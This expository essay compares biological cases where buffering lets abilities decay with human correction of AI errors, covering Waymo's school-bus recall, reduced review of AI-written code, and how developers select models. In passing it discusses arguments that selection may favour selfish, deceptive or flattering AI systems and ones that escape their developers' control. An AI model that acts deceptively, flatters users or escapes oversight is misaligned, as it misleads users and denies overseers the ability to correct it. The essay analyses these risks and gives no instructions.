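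Giant tubeworms on the sea floor are an exception, because they pick up their bacteria afresh in each generation but can't live without them. Aphids are another, because they inherit a defensive bacterium called *Regiella* but suffer little or no harm when they lose it. The figures for defensive bacteria are less reliable, because the benefit of a defence depends on how many enemies the experimenter introduces. The study compares existing partnerships, so it can't prove that inheritance causes dependence. Fisher and colleagues point out that the strongest cases are probably missing, because researchers often can't remove bacteria that live deep in a host's tissues.

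A provider that needs its dependant can't easily withdraw its support. A planthopper gets its phenylalanine from its *Vidania* bacteria, so it would lose by ending its support, as Dewatripont and Maskin's bank would. The insect therefore has to keep supporting a partner that has become less and less capable, a situation biologists call an "evolutionary rabbit hole".

### When it pays to lose a function

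Bacteria can also come to depend on neighbours that get nothing in return. The Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts try to avoid, explains how. According to Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, it applies when a function is useful, takes resources to perform, and leaks some of its benefit to other cells. A mutant that stops performing the function saves those resources and relies on what leaks from its neighbours.

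Hesse and O'Brien emphasise that the neighbours are not cooperating. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants didn't evolve to produce it for that reason. Many bacteria likewise release surplus amino acids because a build-up inside the cell would be toxic, so supplying dependants takes no extra resources. Other neighbours do use resources to make what they supply. Some bacteria secrete the sugary material that holds a protective film together, and cells that secrete none live in the same film.

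The net saving shrinks as more cells stop contributing. Suppose making an amino acid slows a cell's growth by 2 per cent, and a cell that can't make it loses 1 per cent of its growth for every tenth of the population that has stopped making it. The first mutants gain almost the full 2 per cent. Once a fifth of the population has stopped, the loss equals the saving, so the mutants spread no further and the remaining cells keep making the amino acid.

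The hypothesis originally explained why *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant ocean bacterium, lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks down harmful hydrogen peroxide. Other bacteria in the water remove the peroxide. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* adds that competing phytoplankton help, although it can't establish whether they did so when *Prochlorococcus* lost the enzyme.

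Such losses can happen quickly. Hesse and O'Brien describe an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved in surroundings that contained amino acids. In fewer than 2,000 generations, strains appeared that could not make their own and took them from their surroundings or from other strains. However, leakage from neighbours alone may often be too little to make up for the loss. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reports that individual *E. coli* cells that could not make an amino acid grew poorly on what their neighbours leaked, and worse when they clustered together and drained the local supply. They outgrew normal cells only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage exceeded a threshold.

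In these cases, losing the function helps the cell. In its usual surroundings, the cell outgrows cells that do everything themselves, although an observer who tested it alone would call it defective.

### Chaperones as correctors

A damaged gene may still produce a working protein if something corrects the protein. Proteins are long chains that must fold into a particular shape, and a mutation can make a chain fold badly or clump with others. Chaperones are proteins that help other proteins fold. They correct the shape of individual molecules before the fault harms the cell.

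Gilkes, Frampton and colleagues (2024), in *A new lysine biosynthetic enzyme from a bacterial endosymbiont*, studied an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in small sap-feeding insects and causes zebra chip disease in potatoes. The bacterium needs the enzyme to make the amino acid lysine and a component of its cell wall. Few bacteria pass from a mother insect into each egg, so harmful mutations can, by chance, end up in every bacterium of the next generation.

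Such mutations do seem to have harmed the enzyme. It unfolded at 61.5°C, compared with 64.1°C for the *E. coli* version. When the researchers added molecules that the enzyme normally binds, the difference grew to between 7.5 and 9.3 degrees. It also clumped faster. To produce it in working form in *E. coli*, Gilkes and colleagues had to make the cells produce extra GroEL and GroES, two chaperones, whereas the *E. coli* version needs only the usual amount.

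Once folded, the enzyme worked about as efficiently overall as other bacteria's versions, because its tighter binding made up for processing fewer molecules per second.

Gilkes and colleagues propose that chaperones compensate for harmful mutations in the wild too. This is plausible, since the bacterium produces chaperones in abundance and its own GroEL and GroES show little tendency to clump. But nobody has grown the bacterium in a laboratory, so nobody has tested what happens to it with fewer chaperones. The enzyme's four parts touch over a larger area than those of the *E. coli* version, which could also help to hold it together.

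A chaperone repairs the protein but not the gene, so the cell's descendants inherit the fault and more faults can accumulate. Gilkes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which enzymes acquired more destabilising mutations when cells had extra copies of the chaperones GroEL and GroES. Similarly, a person who corrects an AI system's answer may leave the model unchanged.

### Frank's model of buffering and decay

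In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the biologist Steven Frank models how protecting a trait could make it worse. His model has two inherited traits. The direct trait, *d*, does a job, and the buffer, *t*, reduces the harm when the job goes wrong.

His example is a receptor, a molecule that sends a signal when the right molecule binds to it. Wrong molecules also bind, but they detach sooner. If right molecules detach at a rate of 1, wrong ones detach at 1 + *d*, so a receptor with a high *d* distinguishes them well. The buffer is a delay, so the receptor signals only if a molecule stays attached for a time *t*. A right molecule does this with probability exp(−*t*) and a wrong one with probability exp(−(1 + *d*)*t*). With *d* = 1 and *t* = 2, for example, 13.5 per cent of right molecules trigger a signal, but only 1.8 per cent of wrong ones do. The delay loses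 many correct signals but removes a larger share of the false ones.

Two more quantities describe the receptor's circumstances. The cost of making it more discriminating is *c*. The disturbance, *b*, measures how common wrong molecules are and how much harm their signals do. Combining these terms gives the receptor's contribution to fitness:

fitness = exp(−*cd*) × [exp(−*t*) − *b* exp(−(1 + *d*)*t*)]

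The first factor is the toll that discrimination takes on the receptor. The bracket is the benefit of correct signals minus the harm of false ones. For a fixed delay, setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives the value that natural selection favours:

best *d* = ln[*b*(*c* + *t*)/*c*] / *t*

The table shows the results for *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. The last column is for the case where right and wrong molecules bind equally often.

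| Delay *t* | Best *d* | Right molecules that trigger a signal | Correct signals per false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 37% | 11 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 14% | 21 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2% | 41 |

As the delay grows, selection favours a receptor that is worse at telling molecules apart, even though a smaller share of its signals are false. Someone who judged the receptor by that share would think it had improved.

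The table holds the delay fixed, but in Frank's model both traits evolve. With the same *b* and *c*, they settle at *d* = 4.0 and *t* = 0.40. If the disturbance becomes ten times as strong, they rise to about 6.6 and 0.66. If the delay had stayed at 0.40, *d* would have risen to 9.8. Frank calls this kind of shortfall maladaptation. Yet the receptor with *d* = 6.6 has about 15 per cent higher fitness than the one with *d* = 9.8, because it puts fewer resources into discrimination. So a trait can decay in Frank's sense even while it improves and the organism benefits.

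Frank compares this to glasses, which might lead people's natural eyesight to decline over many generations even if they see better than ever with them on.

Frank gives two causes of decay. A buffer reduces the benefit of a good direct trait, so selection favours a less capable version that takes fewer resources to maintain. It also reduces the harm from mutations that damage the trait, so more of them persist. He thinks the first cause is usually stronger, because mutation is generally a weak force. His ranking may not hold for insect symbionts, where Michalik and colleagues describe strong pressure from mutation and a large role for chance. It also depends on the ability taking substantial resources to maintain. If it takes none, selection does not favour a less capable version, and only the accumulation of mutations can degrade the ability.

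Frank (2013), in *Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression*, concedes that the effect may be too weak to matter much, and proposes a test with bacteria that digest food outside their cells. In still surroundings, each cell lives mainly on what its own enzymes digest, but in a well-stirred flask all the cells share the digested food, so a cell's own poor performance hardly reduces its food supply. After many generations, cells from the stirred flask should vary more in how much enzyme they secrete, and may digest food less reliably.

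### Dogs, wolves and a closed box

The comparison between dogs and wolves is more relevant to reasoning, because both solve problems but people provide for most dogs. In *When dogs look back*, Udell (2015) tested them with a plastic box that had a sausage inside and a lid that came off with enough tugging. Only one of 20 dogs opened it, compared with eight of ten wolves, according to Science News' *Dogs flub problem-solving test*. Half of the dogs were pets and half came from shelters.

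According to Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*, the wolves spent about 90 per cent of each two-minute trial working on the box, while the dogs spent 5 per cent or less. When a person encouraged the dogs, they tried harder and a few more succeeded. They tried hardly any harder when alone than when a person stood by in silence. Udell suggests that the dogs may generally depend on people, or defer to them.

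Other experiments use a box that the animal can't open. In *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) first let each animal overturn a container three times to get food. Then they screwed the container to its board and watched for three minutes. The animals included wolves and dogs raised in the same way at a research centre in Austria, as well as free-ranging dogs that lived on the streets in India and had no known owner.

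| Group | Number | Average time to get the food when possible | Looked at a person when it was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 15 | 4 seconds | 11 |
| Dogs raised like the wolves | 14 | 12 seconds | 14 |
| Pet dogs | 19 | 6 seconds | 19 |
| Free-ranging dogs | 11 | 21 seconds | 11 |

Wolves worked at the fixed container for longer than any group of dogs. Three of the four wolves that never looked at a person spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds on it. Among the animals that looked at someone, those that gave up sooner looked sooner and for longer. Once the researchers accounted for how long each animal kept trying, wolves and dogs no longer differed in how soon or how long they looked, so looking at a person may simply be what an animal does after it stops trying.

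Researchers have long interpreted a dog's look at a person as a request for help, which would make it a good strategy. *Synchronous citizen science with dogs* cites laboratory work in which dogs looked more at an owner who was paying attention to them. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues report that Labradors raised in kennels with little human contact looked back later and more briefly than pet Labradors. But the free-ranging dogs in their own study, which had far less experience of people helping them, looked back much as pets did.

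The usual test is also unfair to a dog that is asking for help. The people in the 2017 experiment stood still and avoided eye contact, so looking at them could never produce food. Udell's wolves opened the box 80 per cent of the time. A dog whose owner responds to its look more often than that would get more food by looking than by tugging, even if it tugged as well as a wolf.

However, a dog with a good strategy should stop relying on people when nobody is there to ask. Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*, tested this with 17 dogs and 12 wolves raised in similar conditions. They left food inside a hard plastic ball, and on another day inside a pipe, in an enclosure with no people. Every wolf tested worked at the objects, but three of 17 dogs ignored the ball and five of 15 ignored the pipe. The wolves also persisted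 longer, so dogs give up sooner even when there is nobody present to leave the job to.

Rao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the animals feed. Wolves have to be persistent because between half and nine-tenths of their hunts fail. Dogs mainly scavenge, largely on what people throw away, so they may do better by moving on. In this account, people still provide dogs with food, but not with solutions to problems. The explanation also implies that dogs' lower persistence suits their way of life, which makes it hard to call an error.

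None of these experiments shows that dogs reason worse than wolves. They mostly measure how long an animal keeps trying, and an animal that gives up early may still understand the box. They also compare two living species, so they can't show whether dogs became less persistent or wolves became more so. To distinguish lost ability from good strategy, researchers could reward dogs for persisting when nobody is present, then give them problems that require understanding as well as effort. If the dogs then did as well as equally persistent wolves, they would probably have lost only the inclination to keep trying.

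## Human operators who correct an AI system's mistakes

A driverless taxi that can't interpret a scene may send a person a question, much as a dog may look at a person after giving up on a closed box. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 70 people on duty at any time to answer such questions. These workers correct AI systems' mistakes, as do programmers who read AI-written code before their company uses it.

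### A taxi and a school bus

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children, and must stay stopped. Waymo's cars are also designed not to hold up buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were in its way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the system "reasoned that it should proceed" and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

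The flaw was in the premise that the car was blocking a bus, since a car that is blocking one should move. The new software made this mistake repeatedly in the same kind of situation, so it was a systematic forecasting error. All 3,067 cars with the software were liable to make it, though none hit anyone as a result.

A company can stop an error like this, or soften its effects, at several points.

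| Point of correction | How it would work here | Who pays | Does the AI system change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check and retry | A separate rule blocks any plan to pass an extended stop arm, and the car plans again | The company, for computing; passengers, in delay | No |
| Human review | A person approves each move first, which is too slow for driving but common for code | The company, in wages | No |
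| Remote help | The car asks a person whether the bus's signals are on | The company, in wages | No |
| Refund or fine | The company pays after the car has passed the bus | The company; anyone hurt bears what the money doesn't cover | No |
| Patch | Engineers change the software in every car | The company, for engineering and testing | Yes |

Fines had little effect here. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the Austin school district issued Waymo several $300 tickets. Waymo's filing reports 12 citations for this behaviour. If each was for $300, the total was $3,600, or about $1.20 per car.

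Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, its engineers identified the cause in October, and all the cars had patched software by 17 November, eight weeks after that first case. The patch gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of its way. According to NHTSA's published filing, this changes what a car does once it concludes that it is blocking a bus, but the car may still reach that conclusion too often. A patch can therefore stop a system from acting on a faulty forecast without correcting the forecast.

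### Two systems that look the same to users

Human correction makes it hard for users to judge how well a system reasons. Suppose one system makes an error in 10 per cent of its outputs, and its operators catch 90 per cent of the errors. Another makes an error in 2 per cent, and its operators catch half. Over 10,000 outputs, the first system makes 1,000 errors and the second makes 200, but 100 errors reach users in each case.

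| | Errs in 10%, 90% caught | Errs in 2%, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 900 | 100 |
| Errors that reach users | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors that reach users if the catch rate drops by ten points | 200 (2%) | 120 (1.2%) |

Users see the same error rate from both systems, so their choices don't select for better reasoning. The error rates differ only when the correctors get worse, as in the last row.

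The company that pays the correctors can tell the two systems apart by their repair costs. If repairing an error costs 50 cents, it spends 450 dollars on repairs for the first system and 50 dollars for the second, a difference of 4 cents per output. This difference creates some pressure towards better reasoning, but if checking costs are equal, the worse reasoner still costs less overall if running it is more than 4 cents cheaper per output.

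The arrangement also has to pay for itself:

value of the corrected output > cost of the system + cost of the correctors

In an imaginary shop without tills, cameras record what each customer takes, and staff watch the video whenever the software is unsure. A cashier would cost the shop 80 cents per visit. The cameras and software cost 40 cents per visit and each video review costs a dollar, so the system is cheaper than cashiers as long as staff review fewer than 40 visits in every 100. At 50 reviews per 100 visits, the system costs 90 cents per visit, and cashiers would be cheaper even if every bill it produced were right. If a review cost only 50 cents, the limit would rise to 80 reviews per 100 visits, so cheaper human correction can keep a much worse system in use.

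This shop would learn less from refunds than it does from reviews. A customer charged for milk she put back will probably ask for a refund, but one who wasn't charged for milk he took probably won't mention it. The refund records would show the overcharges but miss most of the undercharges, leaving the shop unaware of the money it lost on them.

### Remote help for robotaxis

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent. The agent answers, and the car's own system decides whether to use the answer. The agents do not watch the cars or steer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents on duty served 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

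Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. If an hour cost Waymo 50 dollars (an invented figure), their work would add roughly 1.50 dollars to the cost of a ride. Wages alone are therefore unlikely to make Waymo remove this protection.

The same figures give very little information about how much the cars depend on the agents. At an average of 30 seconds per request, agents would answer about three and a half requests per ride if they were busy all day, and about one for every three rides if they were busy a tenth of the time.

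In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles get help from remote operators, and all of them refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Replying for the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies" in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret in its reply. It added, without giving numbers, that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers and that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

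Waymo fairly argues that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of its system. Cars may send requests even when they could confidently proceed, so a cautious system might send more than a reckless one. A more useful figure would be the share of rides in which a human agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey asked for a similar figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the driving plan, but didn't get it.

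The companies also differ in what they let their operators do. Aurora's specialists can only advise, while Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. A single industry-wide count of "interventions" would combine yes-or-no answers with cases where a person drove the car.

### When the corrector is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, says that nobody was hurt and that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

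All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it requests help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Moving those jobs to the United States would not have prevented this mistake.

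The usual arithmetic of correction leaves out mistakes of this kind. If a system errs at a rate *e*, its correctors catch a share *c* of the errors, and they spoil a share *f* of the outputs that were right, then

errors that reach users = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

As an AI system improves, its correctors have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil, so they need to become more accurate to be worth having. If a system errs in 10 per cent of cases, correctors who catch 90 per cent of its errors and spoil 1 per cent of its right outputs reduce the error rate to 1.9 per cent. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, correctors who catch half of its errors and spoil the same share of right outputs reduce the rate only to 1.98 per cent.

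Waymo and Tesla both check their operators' work. Waymo measures its operators on correctness and handling time, suspends any who make a mistake until they have retrained, and recertifies everyone every six months. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests. Neither company has published how often its operators are wrong, so *c* and *f* remain unknown. Measuring handling time also gives operators a reason to answer quickly, which may not help them interpret an ambiguous image, such as an unclear picture of a bus.

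### Code that fewer people read

Software companies keep better records of corrections. A programmer who wants to change a company's code usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. If they approve it, someone merges it into the shared code. If it later causes trouble, someone can revert, or undo, it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

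| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it later handled about 310. People skipped about 11 of the 100 and about 99 of the 310. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they couldn't keep up with the volume. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after.

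The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if fewer people were catching errors. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that neither measure captures outages, unnoticed defects, or code that will be hard to maintain.

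The steady revert rate has at least two possible explanations. The AI tools may have written better code, so less review was enough. Or more errors may have got through without yet causing enough trouble for anyone to revert the code. Like the users of the two systems above, the company sees the errors that surface but not how many the tools made or the reviewers missed. To find out, it could plant known errors in a sample of pull requests and count how many the reviewers caught.

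The company paid for both the tools and the people. Its spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer per month, the April figure comes to about 19 dollars per pull request, excluding the cost of staff time. AI-authored changes also took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size.

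In the same comparison, AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review and drew about 9 per cent more human comments. So review fell because the volume of code grew and the company decided to send more code through automated approval, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less attention.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without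 explicit review. AI-assisted changes from developers who did not own the code they were altering went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the reverse for human-only work.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than people's pull requests did, and presents this as a sign of more active review. That may be right, but comments are an uncertain measure of human attention, since bots wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

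### Proof checkers

A tired or hurried reviewer may approve an invalid step, but a proof checker won't. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so no one has to judge whether the argument looks convincing.

With a checker like this, even a very poor reasoner can be useful. Suppose a model writes a valid proof of some theorem only once in 20 attempts. The checker rejects the failures, and after 60 independent attempts there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one has passed. The user then has a valid proof and may never learn how many attempts failed, because the proof doesn't show it. Whoever pays for the computing can see the difference in the bill, since at 10 cents an attempt a proof costs 2 dollars on average, compared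 with 20 cents for a model that succeeds half the time.

The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but not that the statement is what the user meant. A model might mistranslate a question so that the theorem applies only to numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so almost any claim about them is true and easy to prove. A person still has to read the statement, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

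Programmers have weaker tools of the same kind. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and automatic tests reject code that gives the wrong answer on chosen examples. Code can pass both and still fail on an input that nobody tested. Waymo's checks before release missed the school bus error, which came from a change to the cars' predictions rather than to the feature that made them move.

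### How far corrections teach the system

One could object that human correctors also help improve the AI system they protect. Each correction shows what the system should have done, and its developer can use these examples to train it. This training would reduce the errors that the correctors hide. Infant industries protected by tariffs were supposed to learn in a similar way, but an AI developer receives written corrections, thousands at a time.

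Aurora says it reviews recorded sessions of remote help to improve its product. Waymo says its requests for help per mile have fallen, which is consistent with its system learning from remote agents' answers. But in its letter, Waymo credits improvements to the driving system in general and doesn't say how much those answers contributed. Better maps or more test driving could have produced the same decline.

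Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses in its letter to Waymo. Five of them came after the company had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars were now better than human drivers in such situations. The agent's wrong answer came the following January, and federal investigators took up another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

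On 9 November 2026, the regulator announced an inquiry into whether the patch had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This suggests that the cars improved, though schools were closed for part of that time. Learning took months even though one company owned every car, a regulator was asking questions, and cameras on the buses filmed the cars that passed them. Operators may never learn from errors that nobody films.

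The quality of the training data also depends on the reviewers. If a developer treats approved outputs as good examples and corrected outputs as bad ones, any error that a reviewer approves goes into the training data marked as right. Over 10,000 outputs, reviewers correct 900 errors and approve 100 from the system that errs in 10 per cent of cases. For the system that errs in 2 per cent, they correct 100 and approve 100. Approvals without comment are especially doubtful as training examples, because the reviewer may not have read the code. If Waymo had trained its software on the answer from Michigan, it would have taught the cars that a bus with its stop arms out was not a school bus with active signals.

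Corrections may also never reach the AI system's developer. A programmer who rewrites a faulty function the AI wrote repairs her employer's code, but the developer learns of the change only if her employer shares it. An unchanged system can make the same mistake for the next customer, whose reviewers will have to catch it again. If reviewers usually catch such mistakes, the developer has less reason to pay for a better system, much as a longer delay weakens selection for a more discriminating receptor in Frank's model.

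## Developers as the selectors: which reasoning errors pass from one model to the next

Developer selection is an AI company's choice of which models, training methods and product lines to continue, change or retire. A developer can ignore its model's mistakes for a while if customers catch them, but it eventually has to decide what to train and sell next, and that decision can end an error or carry it forward. Developers choose the survivors by criteria they can write down and change, unlike in the usual selection argument, where a monkey that misjudges a branch falls without anyone choosing. An error's chance of persisting therefore depends on whether developers using those criteria penalise, overlook or reward it.

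### Weights, methods and releases

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next in its training text. Later stages adjust them towards answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic checker accepts. This process doesn't involve eliminating competing models. A habit of invalid inference weakens if it lowers the training score, but may otherwise persist.

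Researchers also choose between training methods. They might train two small models on different mixtures of text, test both, and use the better mixture for a large model. Finally, the company decides which finished models to release and how long to offer them.

| What the developer chooses | Usual criteria | How a reasoning error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, during training | Prediction of text, raters' preferences, automatic checks | It doesn't lower the training score |
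| Training methods | Test scores, computing cost | Both methods produce it, or the tests don't cover it |
| Released models | Test scores, safety, user ratings, running cost, revenue | Customers don't notice it, or they like it |

Retiring a model doesn't always get rid of its errors. A model may treat any two things that rise together as cause and effect because that mistake is common in its training text. If the developer deletes the weights and trains a successor on the same text, the error will probably come back. Shareholders have the same problem when they replace an over-optimistic manager using the same hiring procedure. An error can also pass on more directly if the developer starts the new model from the old weights or trains it on the old model's answers.

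### Market competition or breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be selfish and deceptive.

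He was writing about motives, but his argument also applies to reasoning. A market of this kind would remove the errors that make agents lose contests and leave the rest, as competition among firms does in Alchian's account.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too. A dog that bites people is often killed or kept from breeding, so many breeds have become meek, while breeders of fighting dogs have selected for viciousness. They argue that domestication is distinctive because people control reproduction, so the breeders' wishes determine the result. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill.

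A domesticated system isn't necessarily rational, because its developers can select for pleasing answers instead of accurate ones, and they may not know which they are selecting for. Darwin described an "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed merely by keeping the animals they like best. A developer that keeps whichever model its users rate highest might select for flattery in the same way.

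AI lineages also mix more than animal ones, because companies borrow from competitors' products and some publish their models for anyone to copy. Boudry and Friederich take this as a reason why natural selection acts less strongly on AI. This mixing can spread both repairs for reasoning errors and faulty training data between rival companies.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) similarly distinguishes between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control copying, and ecosystem scenarios, in which systems copy themselves and no human sets the criteria. An error can persist in a breeder scenario only if the breeder misses or accepts it, whereas in an ecosystem it can persist as long as the system can still copy itself. Today's commercial models fit the breeder scenario. The next section covers systems that escape their breeders.

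Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how firmly the breeders are in charge. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objections. Hobbyists, platforms and customers all copy and modify AI systems, which Müller and colleagues think looks more like ecology than breeding. A firm may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and the market for speed of release. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, and their different aims made the breeds diverge.

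Boudry's reply seems right about blindness, but the objection still matters for errors. A hospital might reject a model that sounds too sure of itself, while users of an entertainment app might enjoy its confidence. Having many selectors makes an error less likely to appear in every model but more likely to persist in at least one.

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity itself. Boudry answers that chess programs have grown far stronger than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. Whoever is right about control, a developer who wanted to get rid of bad reasoning would select for cognitive capacity, while farmers had no interest in what their animals believed.

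PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case as a commentary in July 2026, with a short reply. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the reply as saying that evaluation of increasingly complex systems "will inevitably be 'phenotypic'", meaning that people will judge them by their behavior rather than their inner workings. He thinks this is probably true, but points out that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already mentioned a risk of this kind of selection. Growers who selected potatoes by their visible traits sometimes got a poisonous variety because a dormant gene had become active.

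The two sides of the exchange largely agree that a tester who sees only answers can't tell a sound inference from a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test.

### A stricter examiner than nature

Even so, developers probably filter errors more strictly than nature does. A toad's rule for what to eat is tested only when something dangerous rolls past, while a developer can ask a model thousands of questions before anyone relies on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes a halfway stage that evolution produced, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called a vicarious selector. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A developer's tests can similarly reject a bad inference before it harms a customer.

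Developers can also compare rivals on the same problems. Suppose one model errs on 10 per cent of problems and another on 9 per cent. Over 10,000 problems, the better model should make about 100 fewer errors, which is roughly 2.4 times the random variation in the difference, even if the models' errors are unrelated. A computer can run this comparison in hours. A football team that improved its fourth-down decisions would have needed about 140 seasons before its expected gain stood out as clearly from chance. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between models with the same confidence would take about a million problems.

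A test can remove an error that would never have harmed the developer. Similarly, a voter loses almost nothing by holding mistaken views on economics, but an examiner could still mark those views wrong. A developer can also reject a model for a single fault, whereas natural selection acts on the whole animal. An animal that misjudges snakes may still leave many offspring if it runs fast and finds food.

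Test scores have risen quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score was then about 0.5 per cent, and by September it was 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. A gain that large is hard to explain unless developers have been removing some kinds of bad reasoning, but we can't tell from the scores which kinds, or how the models behave outside puzzles.

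After release, customers may do some of the filtering. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that models which predict badly in real use "are replaced by competitors that track reality more faithfully". Their explanation starts from shortcuts, which are clues that work only in some contexts. In their simplest example, one feature always gives the right answer, while another gives the right answer in one context and the wrong answer in a second. A model that relies on the unreliable feature keeps making errors for as long as the contexts alternate. If the contexts are equally common, it makes about 500 errors in every 1,000 cases. A model that has found the reliable feature makes errors mainly while it is learning.

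A developer can keep the shortcut and patch each exception. Dittrich and Kinne ask how many contexts a model must meet before this takes more resources than finding the general solution. Suppose the general solution takes 1,000 more units of resources to find, and each patch takes 20. The patched shortcut takes fewer resources until the model has met 50 different contexts, or 500 if each patch takes only 2. They point out that AI systems have abundant computing power for patches, so shortcuts can last much longer in them than in brains, which have to save energy.

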